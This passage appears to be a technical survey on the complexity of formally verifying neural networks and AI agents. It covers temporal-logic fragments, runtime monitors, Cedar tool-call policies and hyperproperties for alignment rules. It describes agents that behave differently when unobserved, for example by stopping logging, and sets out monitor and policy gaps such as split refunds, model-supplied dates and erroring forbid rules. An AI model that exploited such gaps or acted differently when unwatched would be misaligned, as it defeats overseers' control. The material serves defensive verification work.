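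Whether any input meets such a threshold is undecidable, because the automaton can encode Post's correspondence problem. The problem is to arrange pairs of strings, such as (10, 101) and (11, 1), with repeats allowed, so that the first strings join up to the same result as the second strings. The given order works, since both sides give 1011. For any arrangement, one automaton can accept with a probability p whose binary digits encode the first result, and another with probability 1 − q, where q encodes the second. If a coin toss decides which of them runs, the probability of acceptance is ½p + ½(1 − q), which is exactly ½ if and only if the two results are the same.

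Longer strings need longer fractions, so this proof also depends on exact arithmetic. If a recurrent network stores D numbers of k bits each, it is a finite automaton with at most 2^(kD) states, and its emptiness problem is decidable.

| Network | Arithmetic | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | Exact or fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete |
| The same, with future masks and leftmost ties in every layer | Exact or fixed precision | In NEXPTIME |
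| Unmasked transformer, repeating position labels | Fixed precision | In NEXPTIME |
| Averaging transformer, detailed position labels | Bits grow with the logarithm of the input length | Undecidable |
| Softmax transformer, two attention layers, no position labels | Exact | Undecidable |
| Recurrent network | Exact | Undecidable |

### Repeating a small network

A network can also run in a loop without reading new symbols, if each output becomes the next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks that map four numbers between 0 and 1 to four such numbers, with at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The specification is two boxes, each giving a range for every coordinate, and possibly a time limit. The problem is to decide whether any starting point in the first box ever leads into the second.

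The problem is NP-complete if the time limit is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

To prove this, Bournez and colleagues simulate a Turing machine, storing its tape as a number in base 4. A 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1, and a 1 becomes the digit 3, so a tape that starts with 10 becomes 0.31… in base 4. A number that starts with 1 is then at most 1/2, and one that starts with 3 is at least 5/6. A ReLU network needs a gap like this to read the first digit exactly, because its output is continuous. Binary fractions leave no gap, since 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number.

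Most points in a box aren't valid encodings, because they contain the digits 0 and 2. A false solution could start from one of these points. The network therefore uses its fourth number as a flag, which becomes positive when the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to 0. The target box contains only points whose flag is 0.

One Turing machine can simulate all others, so a single fixed network of this kind, applied repeatedly, can run any program if it starts from the right point. No algorithm can decide for every starting point whether this network eventually reaches the target. The starting point is part of the specification and contains the program, so verification is undecidable in expression complexity, where the network is fixed, even though the specification language has only boxes. A fixed feedforward network, by contrast, is easy to check against any list of linear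 constraints.

Bournez and colleagues conclude that the cost of verification grows with the number of steps, and that using narrow networks does not avoid this. Their result matters for neural controllers, which repeatedly choose actions as a physical system changes. Language models also work in a loop when they write intermediate reasoning and read it back. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, note that this makes transformers Turing-complete, so Rice's theorem applies to them.

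### Agents in an unpredictable environment

An agent's next input depends on its environment as well as its own output. In one model of such systems, a feedforward ReLU network observes the state of the environment, a list of real numbers, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to one of several possible next states. For example, an agent might cross a frozen lake on a grid of nine squares. The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in the direction it chose or slide to either side. The specification is a CTL formula about linear inequalities, such as "in every future, the agent never falls into a hole".

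CTL model checking is undecidable for these systems, even if the environment is deterministic and the property being checked is only that the system reaches a certain kind of state. The proof again encodes a Turing machine, this time using two decimal fractions for the tape to the left and right of the head. Suppose these are 0.12 and 0.21. If the machine writes a 1 and moves right, the left fraction becomes (1 + 0.12)/10 = 0.112. The machine then reads the 2 from the right fraction, which becomes 0.1.

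In this setting, the undecidability comes from the loop and the unlimited precision of the state. The environment can do all the computing while the agent always chooses the same action, or the network can do the computing while the environment just carries out its actions. A simpler agent may therefore be no easier to verify. The frozen lake itself has only nine states, so ordinary model checking can handle it.

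A time limit in the specification makes the problem decidable. Bounded CTL replaces "always" and "eventually" with "for the next k steps" and "within k steps". Checking it is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "no" answers a nondeterministic machine can confirm in exponential time. The method searches for a violation by translating the system and the negated formula into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the formula requires every future to be good, one bad future violates it, so one copy of the constraints on the later steps is enough. If it requires just one future to be good, it fails only when every future is bad, so the method needs a copy for every branch. With three possible successors at each step, looking ten steps ahead requires 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies at the last step. A second version of the method checks the branches in parallel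 and stops at the first violation.

Bounded CTL is well suited to finding failures that happen soon after the start. But its formulas only cover a fixed number of steps, so it can't state that the agent will never fall into a hole, or that it will eventually reach the goal.

### Graph neural networks

For networks that read graphs, whether verification is decidable can depend on a single property in the specification language. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies networks in which every node of a graph has a vector. In each layer, a node adds up its neighbours' vectors and feeds the sum, together with its own vector, into a small ReLU network. A node classifier gives an output for one chosen node, whereas a graph classifier computes its output from the sum of all nodes' final vectors.

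For node classifiers, verification is decidable if the specification limits the number of neighbours per node and uses linear constraints on the vectors and the output. A two-layer network can only use information from nodes within two steps. If each node has at most three neighbours, this neighbourhood corresponds to a tree with at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. The algorithm goes through all such trees, turns the computation on each into a feedforward network, and solves an ordinary reachability problem for that network.

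Verification of graph classifiers is undecidable if the input can be a graph of any size, even when the output specification is as simple as "the output equals 0". Sälzer and Lange again use Post's correspondence problem to prove this. A graph represents a possible solution as two chains of nodes, one for each joined string, and extra edges mark where the pieces begin. The classifier checks each node's surroundings, and the total is 0 only if every check succeeds.

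Changing the specification alone can also produce this difference. Verifying a node classifier becomes undecidable if the input specification can require one node to be connected to all the others, because that node can then collect the results of the checks at all the others. The classifier still has the same kinds of layers, and only the set of allowed inputs changes.

The decidable case covers most of the robustness properties studied by then, such as whether a few changes to the edges of a given graph can alter a node's class. Limiting the changes also limits the number of neighbours. Sälzer and Lange left open exactly where the boundary between the two kinds of specification lies.

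### Programs instead of trained transformers

Another approach is to replace the transformer with a program that is easier to analyse. Jiang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language that captures many of the tasks transformers can learn. A C-RASP program evaluates a list of rules at each position of the input. For example, four rules can recognise balanced square brackets:

1. Count the opening brackets so far.
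2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Record a violation if there are more closing than opening brackets.
4. Accept if there has been no violation and the two counts are equal.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is a stream of values. A count becomes a variable that adds 0 or 1 to its previous value. The model checker Kind2 can then test whether a program accepts any input, whether two programs are equivalent, or whether one accepts only inputs that the other accepts. If a test fails, Kind2 returns a counterexample.

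Emptiness is still undecidable for C-RASP, so Kind2 can't succeed on every program, but it did well on small ones. In one experiment, a search procedure looked for smaller versions of 18 programs, and Kind2 checked whether each candidate was equivalent to the original. Each counterexample guided the next round. The procedure found an equivalent program for 15 of the 18 within five minutes. For balanced brackets, this took 21 rounds and about 42 seconds of checking in total. The method also succeeded in 11 of 18 cases on a harder task, which was to learn a program from examples while proving that it accepted nothing outside a given specification.

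These proofs apply to the programs and not to any trained transformer. The search builds each program directly from examples, and the known translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised models. C-RASP also can't express everything that transformers learn. *The Counting Power of Transformers* proves that C-RASP is limited to linear comparisons between counts, such as "there are more a's than b's". In the paper's experiments, transformers efficiently learned non-linear rules, such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's".

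## Restricted specification languages and what they make tractable

Removing operators from a specification language makes its specifications easier to check, but the language can then express fewer requirements. How much easier checking becomes depends on which operators remain, and the improvement is often smaller than one might expect.

Researchers who study LTL fragments usually ask whether some run of a system satisfies a formula. A verifier looks for a run that violates a rule, which is a run that satisfies the rule's negation. Negation swaps "always" with "eventually" and "and" with "or", so a restriction on rules becomes the mirror-image restriction on their negations. Unless stated otherwise, the complexity results below are for checking a rule on all runs of an explicitly described system, measured in the size of both the rule and the system. For full LTL, this problem is PSPACE-complete.

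### LTL with only "eventually"

Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding whether some run satisfies a formula is NP-complete if "eventually" is the only temporal operator. The fragment can also express "always", because G p means the same as ¬F ¬p. Deciding whether all runs satisfy a formula is therefore coNP-complete.

Rules of this kind are easier to verify because any rule that fails does so on some run of polynomial length that ends in a loop. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess this run and check it in time proportional to the length of the run times the length of the formula, as Markey (2004) recalls in *Past is for Free*. In full LTL, the shortest violating run can be exponentially long.

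The fragment whose only temporal operator is "eventually" can't express "never act before approval". Suppose one run repeats idle, acting, idle, approved forever, and another repeats idle, approved, idle, acting. The first breaks the rule and the second obeys it. But both start in idle, and at every point in both runs, all three kinds of state occur again later, so any formula in the fragment has the same truth value at the start of both.

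Adding the past operator "once", which means "now or at some earlier point", solves this problem. The rule becomes G(acting → once approved), and Markey shows that checking stays coNP-complete. He also found that in many fragments that already allow a future operator, adding its past counterpart does not change the complexity class. Past operators can also make formulas exponentially shorter.

Even with "once", the fragment can't express "act only if nobody has revoked the approval since it was given". That rule needs the operator "since", the past counterpart of "until": G(acting → (¬revoked since approved)). Rules that combine "always" with "since" are PSPACE-complete to check, so in the worst case the restriction no longer makes checking easier.

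Model checking is trivial but useless when formulas use "since" without any future operator. Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008), in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*, point out that a run has no past at its first step, so "p since q" is true there exactly if q is. The formula therefore reduces to a statement about the initial state, which one can evaluate in logarithmic space.

### Safety rules

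A safety property, such as "never delete the log", is a requirement whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as "every request eventually gets approval", so no finite run can violate it. If all rules are safety properties, the verifier only has to search for a bad finite run and can skip the search for cycles.

Restricting rules to safety properties simplifies the checking algorithm but doesn't always lower the complexity class. Rules that put "always" in front of past formulas are safety properties, yet checking them is PSPACE-complete if the past formulas use "since". However, Markey shows that checking is coNP-complete for rules built from "always" and "next" in which negation applies only to basic facts. One such rule is G(alarm → X stopped), which requires the agent to stop one step after any alarm.

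Replacing "always" with "eventually" in this fragment makes checking PSPACE-complete. A violation of an "always" rule needs only a few bad moments, and the verifier can shorten the run between them. The condition for violating an "eventually" rule can contain "always" and "next", which together can require every step to follow correctly from the one before, so it can describe the computation of a machine with polynomial memory. Markey corrected a related claim in which Sistla and Clarke had overlooked this asymmetry.

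The rule that every request eventually gets approval is not expressible as a safety property, but engineers can replace it with a rule that sets a deadline. "Every request gets approval within ten steps" is a safety property, and they can write it using "always" and "next". The formula gets longer as the deadline gets later, unless the language has a shorter notation for repeated "next".

### Fewer logical connectives

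Bauland and colleagues also restricted the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and called the resulting fragments good, bad and ugly. The good fragments are very easy to check (in NLOGSPACE), while the bad ones are NP-hard. The paper left open the complexity of the ugly ones, which combine "exclusive or" as the only connective with certain sets of temporal operators, such as "always" alone.

One tractable fragment describes violations with formulas built from "always", "eventually" and "or". The corresponding rules use "and" instead of "or", for example "never delete the log, and report to the overseer again and again". A nondeterministic algorithm can check these rules in logarithmic memory, because it can guess a violating run piece by piece and discard the earlier pieces. The rules can't contain conditions that link different times, such as "if the agent is waiting, approval eventually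 comes", because "if A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B".

Allowing "and" in the violation makes the problem NP-hard, even with "eventually" as the only temporal operator. Sistla and Clarke proved this by a reduction from 3-SAT in which a single run has to visit states with many different labels. Some specifications in the larger fragment remain easy, because a verifier can still check a list of conditional rules one at a time. Classifying specifications by their operators doesn't separate such a list from one long formula that requires a single run to meet many conditions.

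"Until" is NP-hard with no connectives at all, which Bauland and colleagues call their most surprising hardness result. Their proof nests formulas in this way:

φ₁ = true U (a₁ U b₁), φ₂ = φ₁ U (a₂ U b₂), and so on.

The labels make a₂ U b₂ false at the first state, so φ₂ can be true there only if φ₁ is also true there. Nesting the formulas therefore acts as "and". The rest of the proof encodes 3-SAT with a system of forks.

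### Fragments of CTL

Checking CTL on an explicit description of a system already takes time linear in the sizes of the formula and the system, so the question for its fragments is whether parallel computers can check them faster. Parallelism probably can't speed up P-complete problems, and *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* proves that CTL model checking remains P-complete with any single temporal operator, as long as negation is unrestricted.

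The complexity falls only if negation never applies to a temporal operator and the formula's temporal operators all come from one of two pairs: "in some next state" and "in some future, eventually", or "in every next state" and "in every future, always". The problem is then complete for LOGCFL, a class between NLOGSPACE and P. With enough processors, problems in this class take time proportional to (log n)², which is about 400 for an input of size one million.

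The easier fragment includes "in every future, the agent never deletes the log" but excludes the rule that approval always remains possible, AG(waiting → EF approved), because that rule combines "in every future" with "in some future".

### Finite runs and automata

Many AI tasks end, so a specification could use LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which interprets formulas over runs with a last step. *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an important formalism in both verification and AI. Checking LTLf is still PSPACE-complete, but the verifier can use ordinary finite automata, which are simpler to handle than Büchi automata.

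Some formulas mean something different on finite runs. "Always eventually report" requires infinitely many reports on an infinite run, but on a finite run it only requires a report at the last step, because that report satisfies "eventually" at every earlier step. The language therefore can't require an agent to keep reporting for as long as it might run.

Another option is to write the specification as a deterministic automaton. The verifier then skips the translation from a formula and takes the product with the system, in time proportional to the product of their sizes. To find violations, it swaps the automaton's accepting and rejecting states. On finite runs, such automata can express everything LTL can and more. For example, a two-state automaton can require an even number of steps, which no LTL formula can do.

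A deterministic automaton can be much larger than the equivalent LTL formula. The rule about authorisation codes has a short LTL formula, but its deterministic automaton needs more than four billion states for 5-bit codes. The exponential growth is now in the size of the verifier's input rather than in its running time on that input.

Past formulas lie between the two. Whether "p since q" is true now depends only on the current facts and on whether it was true one step ago, so a deterministic automaton can store one bit per subformula and needs at most 2ⁿ states for n subformulas, instead of doubly exponentially many. Artale, Geatti and colleagues, in *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, show how to rewrite formulas with "next" and "eventually" as past formulas in singly exponential time, though the result can be much longer.

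| Rules built from | Checking all runs | A requirement that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" and "eventually" | coNP-complete | Never act before approval |
| The same, with "once" | coNP-complete | Act only if nobody has revoked the approval |
| "Always" and "next", negating only basic facts | coNP-complete | Every request eventually gets approval |
| "Always" with "since" | PSPACE-complete | Every request eventually gets approval |
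| LTL on finite traces | PSPACE-complete | Keep reporting forever |
| Deterministic automata on finite runs | System × automaton | None that LTL on finite traces can express, but the automaton may be huge |

### Building a system from its specification

Synthesis is the problem of constructing a system that satisfies a specification whatever the environment does. The specification is the only input, so all the hardness comes from it. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, compared with PSPACE-complete for checking an existing system.

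Constructing a system takes more computation than checking one because the system has to choose each output before it knows the next input. A checking algorithm can guess how a run will continue, but the system can't rely on guesses about its environment. The standard method therefore turns the formula into a deterministic automaton, which can be doubly exponentially large, and then solves a game on it between the system and the environment.

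The fragment GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", avoids this translation. Its specifications describe the allowed initial states and the allowed single steps of each side, plus one implication about what happens again and again:

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

Here the a's are assumptions about the environment and the g's are the system's goals. For example, if the overseer keeps answering, the agent must keep completing tasks. The rule that every request eventually gets a reply also fits this form if we add one variable, "pending". A request sets it, a reply clears it, and the goal is that "pending" is false again and again.

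The algorithm resembles the one for deciding whether an agent can force approval. It looks for a set of states from which the system can always force its way to the next goal without leaving the set, with the system pursuing the goals in rotation. The system may also stop making progress if one of the assumptions permanently fails. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and goals. But each combination of the variables' values is a state, so 20 yes-or-no variables give about a million states.

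GR(1) allows only one such implication. Suppose an agent works for two overseers and should keep serving each one who keeps answering. This requirement takes two implications, one per overseer. Combining them into one would weaken the requirement, because the agent could stop serving the first overseer if the second fell silent.

### Monitoring a single run

Runtime monitoring restricts the question rather than the specification language by checking only one run, either from a log or as it happens. With a deterministic automaton, the monitor uses a table to find the next state from its current state and the latest event. It doesn't use the network's weights, so a run of a million events takes a million lookups whether a small program or a large transformer produced it.

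The monitor doesn't need to store the whole automaton either, only its current state. For the rule about 5-bit authorisation codes, that state is 32 bits, one for each code, and the monitor sets a code's bit when a supervisor issues that code. For 20-bit codes, the state takes about a million bits, or 131 kilobytes. A verifier that considers all runs may have to search an enormous number of these states, whereas a monitor visits only one per event.

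A clean log doesn't guarantee that the next run will satisfy the specification. The monitor may also detect a violation too late, for example after the agent has deleted the log. For liveness properties, it can't detect a violation at all, because an overdue approval might still arrive.

If a monitor checks each action before it takes effect and blocks every action that would break a safety rule, then every run that passes through the monitor obeys the rule, whatever the network computes. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and make sure the agent can't bypass it, which is usually much easier than verifying the network.

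### Cedar, a small language for permissions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses this approach for AI agents. Policies in its Cedar language specify who may perform which action on which resource, and under what conditions. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, AWS (2026) announced on 3 March that customers could apply Cedar policies to agents' use of tools. A gateway between the agent and its tools uses these policies to allow or deny each call.

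AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor, because false instructions or its own errors can lead it to take harmful actions. In the post's example of a shop's customer-service agent, one policy permits bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The gateway denies any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy.

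The policy language Cedar has no general loops, and evaluating a policy has no side effects. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that these limits let a compiler translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas about numbers, strings and sets have solutions. To compare two sets of policies, the compiler writes a formula that has a solution exactly when one set allows some request that the other denies. The solver either finds such a request or proves that none exists. On the paper's example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

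One detail of the translation shows how easily a specification language can become too rich. Cedar lets users belong to teams and teams belong to other teams, but no team may contain itself through a chain of memberships. Cutler and colleagues found that encoding this condition with a "for all" statement about teams, or using other such statements, makes the problem undecidable, so the solver may time out or fail to give an answer. Their compiler instead states the condition only for the users, teams and resources that the policies can refer to. This list is always finite because Cedar has no general loops, and the analysis remains exact.

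Analysis of Cedar policies is decidable but hard in the worst case. Cedar's conditions can combine yes-or-no attributes with "and", "or" and "not", so deciding whether a policy ever allows anything is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The analysis is fast in practice because typical policies are small and have a simple structure.

AgentCore uses the analysis to find mistakes. An administrator can describe a policy in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into Cedar. Cedar then checks that the policy refers to real tools and parameters, and the solver looks for policies that allow everything or nothing. In one of AWS's examples, a refund policy requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, so it can never apply. The solver can also show the effect of a change. In another example, a new condition in an exception looks stricter but allows more, including an order for 73 limited-edition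 items that the old policy would have blocked. These checks can't detect a consistent policy that differs from what the administrator meant.

Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. A policy can limit each refund to less than $500, but it can't by itself limit the total for a day, so three refunds of $499 would all pass. To enforce a daily limit, the application has to keep a running total and include it with each request. "Never act before approval" likewise requires the application to record the approval. As with fairness in CTL, part of the requirement moves from the specification to the system.

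The gateway also depends on the data it receives. AWS notes that a customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, whereas the quantities and product types come from the model's own tool call. Another example policy forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it reads from the tool call. If the model gives a wrong date, the gateway may allow a refund that the rule should block, unless the tool checks the date itself. A "forbid" policy can also fail to block anything because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance if administrators use it.

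### The network's own share of the cost

Restricting a specification language can't make verification easier than checking the simplest rule the language can still express. If a language can express "the network accepts nothing", an algorithm for the whole language also solves the emptiness problem. That problem is EXPSPACE-complete for the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues studied, so verifying them against any such language is EXPSPACE-hard.

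For these transformers, using a smaller specification language than full LTL on finite traces doesn't lower the complexity class. We can solve the emptiness problem in exponential memory by translating the transformer into an LTL formula and testing whether any sequence satisfies it. To check that every sequence the transformer accepts satisfies an LTL formula φ, we add "and not φ" to the translated formula and run the same test. Checking against full LTL is therefore also in EXPSPACE.

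The same limit applies to other systems. Checking whether a ReLU network's output is never positive is coNP-complete, and checking whether a concurrent program can reach an accepting state is PSPACE-complete, even though both specifications are simple. A simpler specification language can still reduce the running time within these classes. To reach a lower complexity class, engineers have to restrict the network or stop checking all inputs, as runtime monitoring does.

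## What alignment requirements demand of a specification language

A small specification language is useful only if it can express the requirements that matter. Five requirements come up often in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. An agent should act only with approval, stop when told to, behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, leave people able to regain control, and not cause false beliefs.

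LTL can express the rules about approval and stopping, because each run on its own either obeys or breaks them. The rule about observation compares several runs, the rule about control concerns what people could do, and the rule about false beliefs depends on how people would have acted with other information. Each of these three rules needs a richer language than LTL. Unless stated otherwise, the complexity results below keep the rule fixed and measure growth with the size of an explicitly described system.

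### Acting only with approval

The requirement "never act without approval" is the safety property G(acting → once approved), which can be checked in nondeterministic logarithmic space (NLOGSPACE). A specification language limited to safety properties can therefore express it.

If a rule only requires an approval at some point before each action, one approval permits every later action. If each action needs its own approval, the rule must require that no other action has happened since the latest approval, and expressing that takes the operator "since". That operator can make checking much harder, but for this rule the verifier only has to store one extra bit.

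The rule also can't ensure that the overseer approves the right actions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an example in which acting is worth −2 to the human, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. An agent that always waits for approval obeys the rule but still causes the worse outcome every time.

### Stopping after an order

The requirement "if people tell the agent to stop, it eventually stops" is the liveness property G(told → F stopped). It uses only the operators "always" and "eventually", and checking it also takes logarithmic memory. Adding a two-step deadline makes it the safety property G(told → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ XX stopped)).

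Choosing the deadline can be difficult because a short one rejects an agent that needs more time to shut down a machine safely, while a long one lets an agent continue doing damage. Another safety rule, "start no new task after the order", accepts an agent that never finishes its current task.

A rule that the agent must eventually stop, with no deadline, is weaker than it looks. If a finite system satisfies the rule, the agent always stops within as many steps as the system has states, because a longer run would revisit a state and the agent could repeat that loop forever. But for a system of 40 components with two states each, that limit is 2⁴⁰ steps, or almost 13 days at a million steps per second. If the system satisfies the rule only under a fairness assumption, there may be no limit, because the assumption can exclude the run that repeats the loop forever.

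One could also require all runs to meet some common deadline, without choosing that deadline in advance. Finkbeiner (2025) notes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that HyperLTL can't express this requirement, although it is the best-known logic for comparing runs with each other. A first-order logic that can refer to the same moment on different runs can express it.

### Behaving the same when unobserved

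A hyperproperty is a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the concept because requirements on single runs can't express some security policies, such as secure information flow.

The rule about observation is similar. Suppose one agent is always cautious and another is always reckless. Both behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, so a correct specification must accept both. If the specification is a requirement on single runs, it must then accept all four kinds of run: cautious and reckless, each with and without an observer. A third agent is cautious when observed and reckless otherwise. All its runs are among those four kinds, so the specification accepts it too, even though it breaks the rule.

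A safety rule that checks single runs can forbid reckless behaviour only if its author knows in advance what that behaviour looks like. It can't detect an unexpected difference between how a system behaves when it is observed and when it isn't.

HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced, puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula. Each basic fact carries the name of the run it refers to. For a deterministic agent, the rule is:

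∀π ∀π′ (action_π ↔ action_π′) W ¬(task_π ↔ task_π′)

The operator W, "weak until", is like U except that the second part may never become true. The formula requires any two runs to contain the same actions for as long as the agent receives the same tasks. It doesn't restrict whether anyone is watching, so the two runs may differ in that respect.

### Checking two copies of the system

An ordinary verifier can check a rule about two runs of a system if two copies of the system run side by side. *Secure information flow by self-composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011) uses this method to turn secure information flow into a safety property of a program combined with a renamed copy of itself.

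For example, an agent could have four states: start, watched, alone and cheating. From start, it moves to watched if someone is observing and to alone if not. It logs its actions in both states. If a hard task arrives while it is alone, it moves to cheating, stays there and stops logging.

1. Make two copies of the agent. The combined system has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of states.
2. Give both copies the same tasks, but let the presence of an observer differ.
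3. Check the safety property "never reach a pair in which exactly one copy is logging".

The search starts at (start, start), moves to (watched, alone), and reaches (watched, cheating) after a hard task. In that last pair, the first copy is logging and the second isn't, so the path is a counterexample of two runs. Only eight of the 16 pairs are reachable. The pair (alone, cheating), for instance, can't occur because two unobserved copies with the same tasks always move together.

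This makes the specification simpler and the system larger. For an agent with a million states, a rule about two runs produces 10¹² pairs of states, and a rule about three runs produces 10¹⁸ triples. But the memory needed only doubles or triples, because the search stores two or three current states instead of one. Checking rules that use only "for all" quantifiers therefore stays in NLOGSPACE. If a circuit describes the system, copying it for a rule about two runs only doubles the description. The model checker MCHyper copies the circuit and adds a small one that detects violations.

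Runtime monitoring becomes harder too, because a single run can't show a violation. Finkbeiner describes monitors that store earlier runs and compare each new one with them. After 1,000 runs, a monitor for a rule that relates two runs has compared up to 499,500 pairs.

### Random agents and alternating quantifiers

Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so two runs can differ even if observation has no effect. The deterministic rule would reject almost every such agent. A more suitable rule is that everything the agent does, it could also do while someone is watching:

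∀π ∃π′ G(watched_π′ ∧ (task_π ↔ task_π′) ∧ (action_π ↔ action_π′))

This has the same form as noninference, a security policy under which every run must have a counterpart that looks the same to an outsider but contains no secret input.

The change from "for all" to "there exists" makes checking harder. To find a violation, the verifier has to show that no observed run matches the current one. It can't just follow one candidate, since another might have matched. It has to keep track of every state that a matching run could have reached so far. For an agent with a million states, this set takes a million bits to store, whereas the current state takes only 20. Each further alternation adds another exponential:

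| Quantifiers over runs | Cost as the system grows |
|---|---|
| Only "for all", or only "there exists" | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| One alternation | PSPACE-complete |
| Two alternations | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Three alternations | Memory doubly exponential in the size of the system |

The difficulty of checking a rule also depends on the system's structure. If the system has no cycles apart from its final states, checking a rule with one alternation is only NP-complete or coNP-complete, depending on which quantifier comes first. An agent whose tasks always end after a fixed number of steps has this structure. If the system is a tree, checking needs only logarithmic memory for any fixed number of alternations.

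The specification therefore determines how fast the computation needed for verification grows with the size of the system, and that computation also grows with the length of the formula. For HyperCTL*, the branching-time counterpart of HyperLTL, *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* proves that the memory needed grows as a tower of exponentials in the length of the formula. The tower is at most one level lower in the size of the system.

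In practice, extra alternations can require less computation than these bounds suggest. *AutoHyper* (2023) ran a model checker on random formulas with one to four alternations. The running time clearly increased with each alternation, but far more slowly than in the worst case. But random formulas may be easier to check than the ones engineers write.

Another method treats the rule as a game. One player chooses the unobserved run step by step while the other chooses a matching observed run. A winning strategy for the second player proves the rule. The method can miss valid proofs because the second player has to choose each step without knowing the rest of the unobserved run.

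Even this rule only compares which runs are possible. Suppose an agent skips its log in half of its unobserved runs and in one in a million observed runs. Every unobserved run still has an observed counterpart, so the agent passes. Detecting the difference requires a logic that compares probabilities.

### Comparing two runs of a neural network

For a feedforward network, a run is a single pass from input to output, and self-composition places two copies of the network side by side. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction. One of the paper's properties, global fairness, requires the network to put two inputs in the same class if they differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are otherwise nearly the same. Replacing the sensitive attribute with an input that indicates whether the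 network is being observed gives the rule "behave the same whether or not observed".

Almost every useful classifier breaks a strict rule that nearly identical inputs must get the same class, because dividing a continuous input space into classes puts some nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a boundary. Athavale and colleagues therefore require the same class only if the network's confidence in one of the two answers exceeds a threshold. The confidence comes from a softmax layer, which existing verifiers didn't support, so they replace softmax with linear bounds.

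Copying a network with 100 ReLU neurons raises the number of conceivable activation patterns from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²⁰⁰, but the verification problem stays in NP. In 2017, researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of the time. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), later work showed it had become feasible, possibly because trained networks use only a small fraction of their conceivable activation patterns.

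For years, the standard specification format was a further obstacle. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the format used in VNN-COMP, allows a specification to refer to just one application of one network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that it can't refer to hidden neurons, or express hyperproperties without special tools. Engineers got around the single-application limit by merging two copies of a network into one file. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) note in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* that the merged file isn't the deployed network, and that the solver can't reuse results from one copy for the other.

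*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes these limits by letting a specification declare several networks and mark one as equal to another. To check the rule about observation, an engineer declares the network twice, requires the two inputs to agree except in the entry for observation, and asks whether the outputs can differ. Because the two copies are marked as equal, the solver can share its bounds between them.

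However, each query still checks only whether some inputs satisfy a formula without quantifiers. Daggitt and colleagues can compile specifications with "for all" or "there exists", but not with one nested inside the other. These tools therefore still cannot handle the rule for random agents.

### Regaining control

"People can always regain control" is a requirement about what people are able to do, which CTL can't quite express. The formula AG EF control means that a future with human control always remains possible, but reaching it may depend on the AI's cooperation. AG AF control is too strong because it requires control to return even if people do nothing.

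Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) fills the gap with the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means that the group A has a strategy that works whatever everyone else does. The rule becomes:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨people⟩⟩F control

The empty group ∅ controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G means "always, in every future", the same as AG in CTL. If the group contains everyone, including the AI, the ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ operator is equivalent to CTL's E.

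On an explicit description, the algorithm is essentially the one for deciding whether an agent can force approval. It runs in time proportional to the length of the formula times the number of transitions, and the problem is P-complete.

The number of transitions can be very large, though. If 20 participants each choose between two moves, a full table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries per state. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) study shorter encodings in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*. One is a list of conditions, such as "if participant 1 chooses stop, go to the halted state; otherwise continue". At each step of its search, the algorithm has to decide whether a group of participants has a combination of moves that works against every combination of the others' moves. With this encoding, checking ATL is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial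 time if it gets instant answers to questions of this "exists, for all" form. In another encoding, each participant's move is a set of allowed next states, and exactly one state is in all the chosen sets. The problem is then complete for Δ₂ᴾ, which is defined the same way but with instant answers to NP questions.

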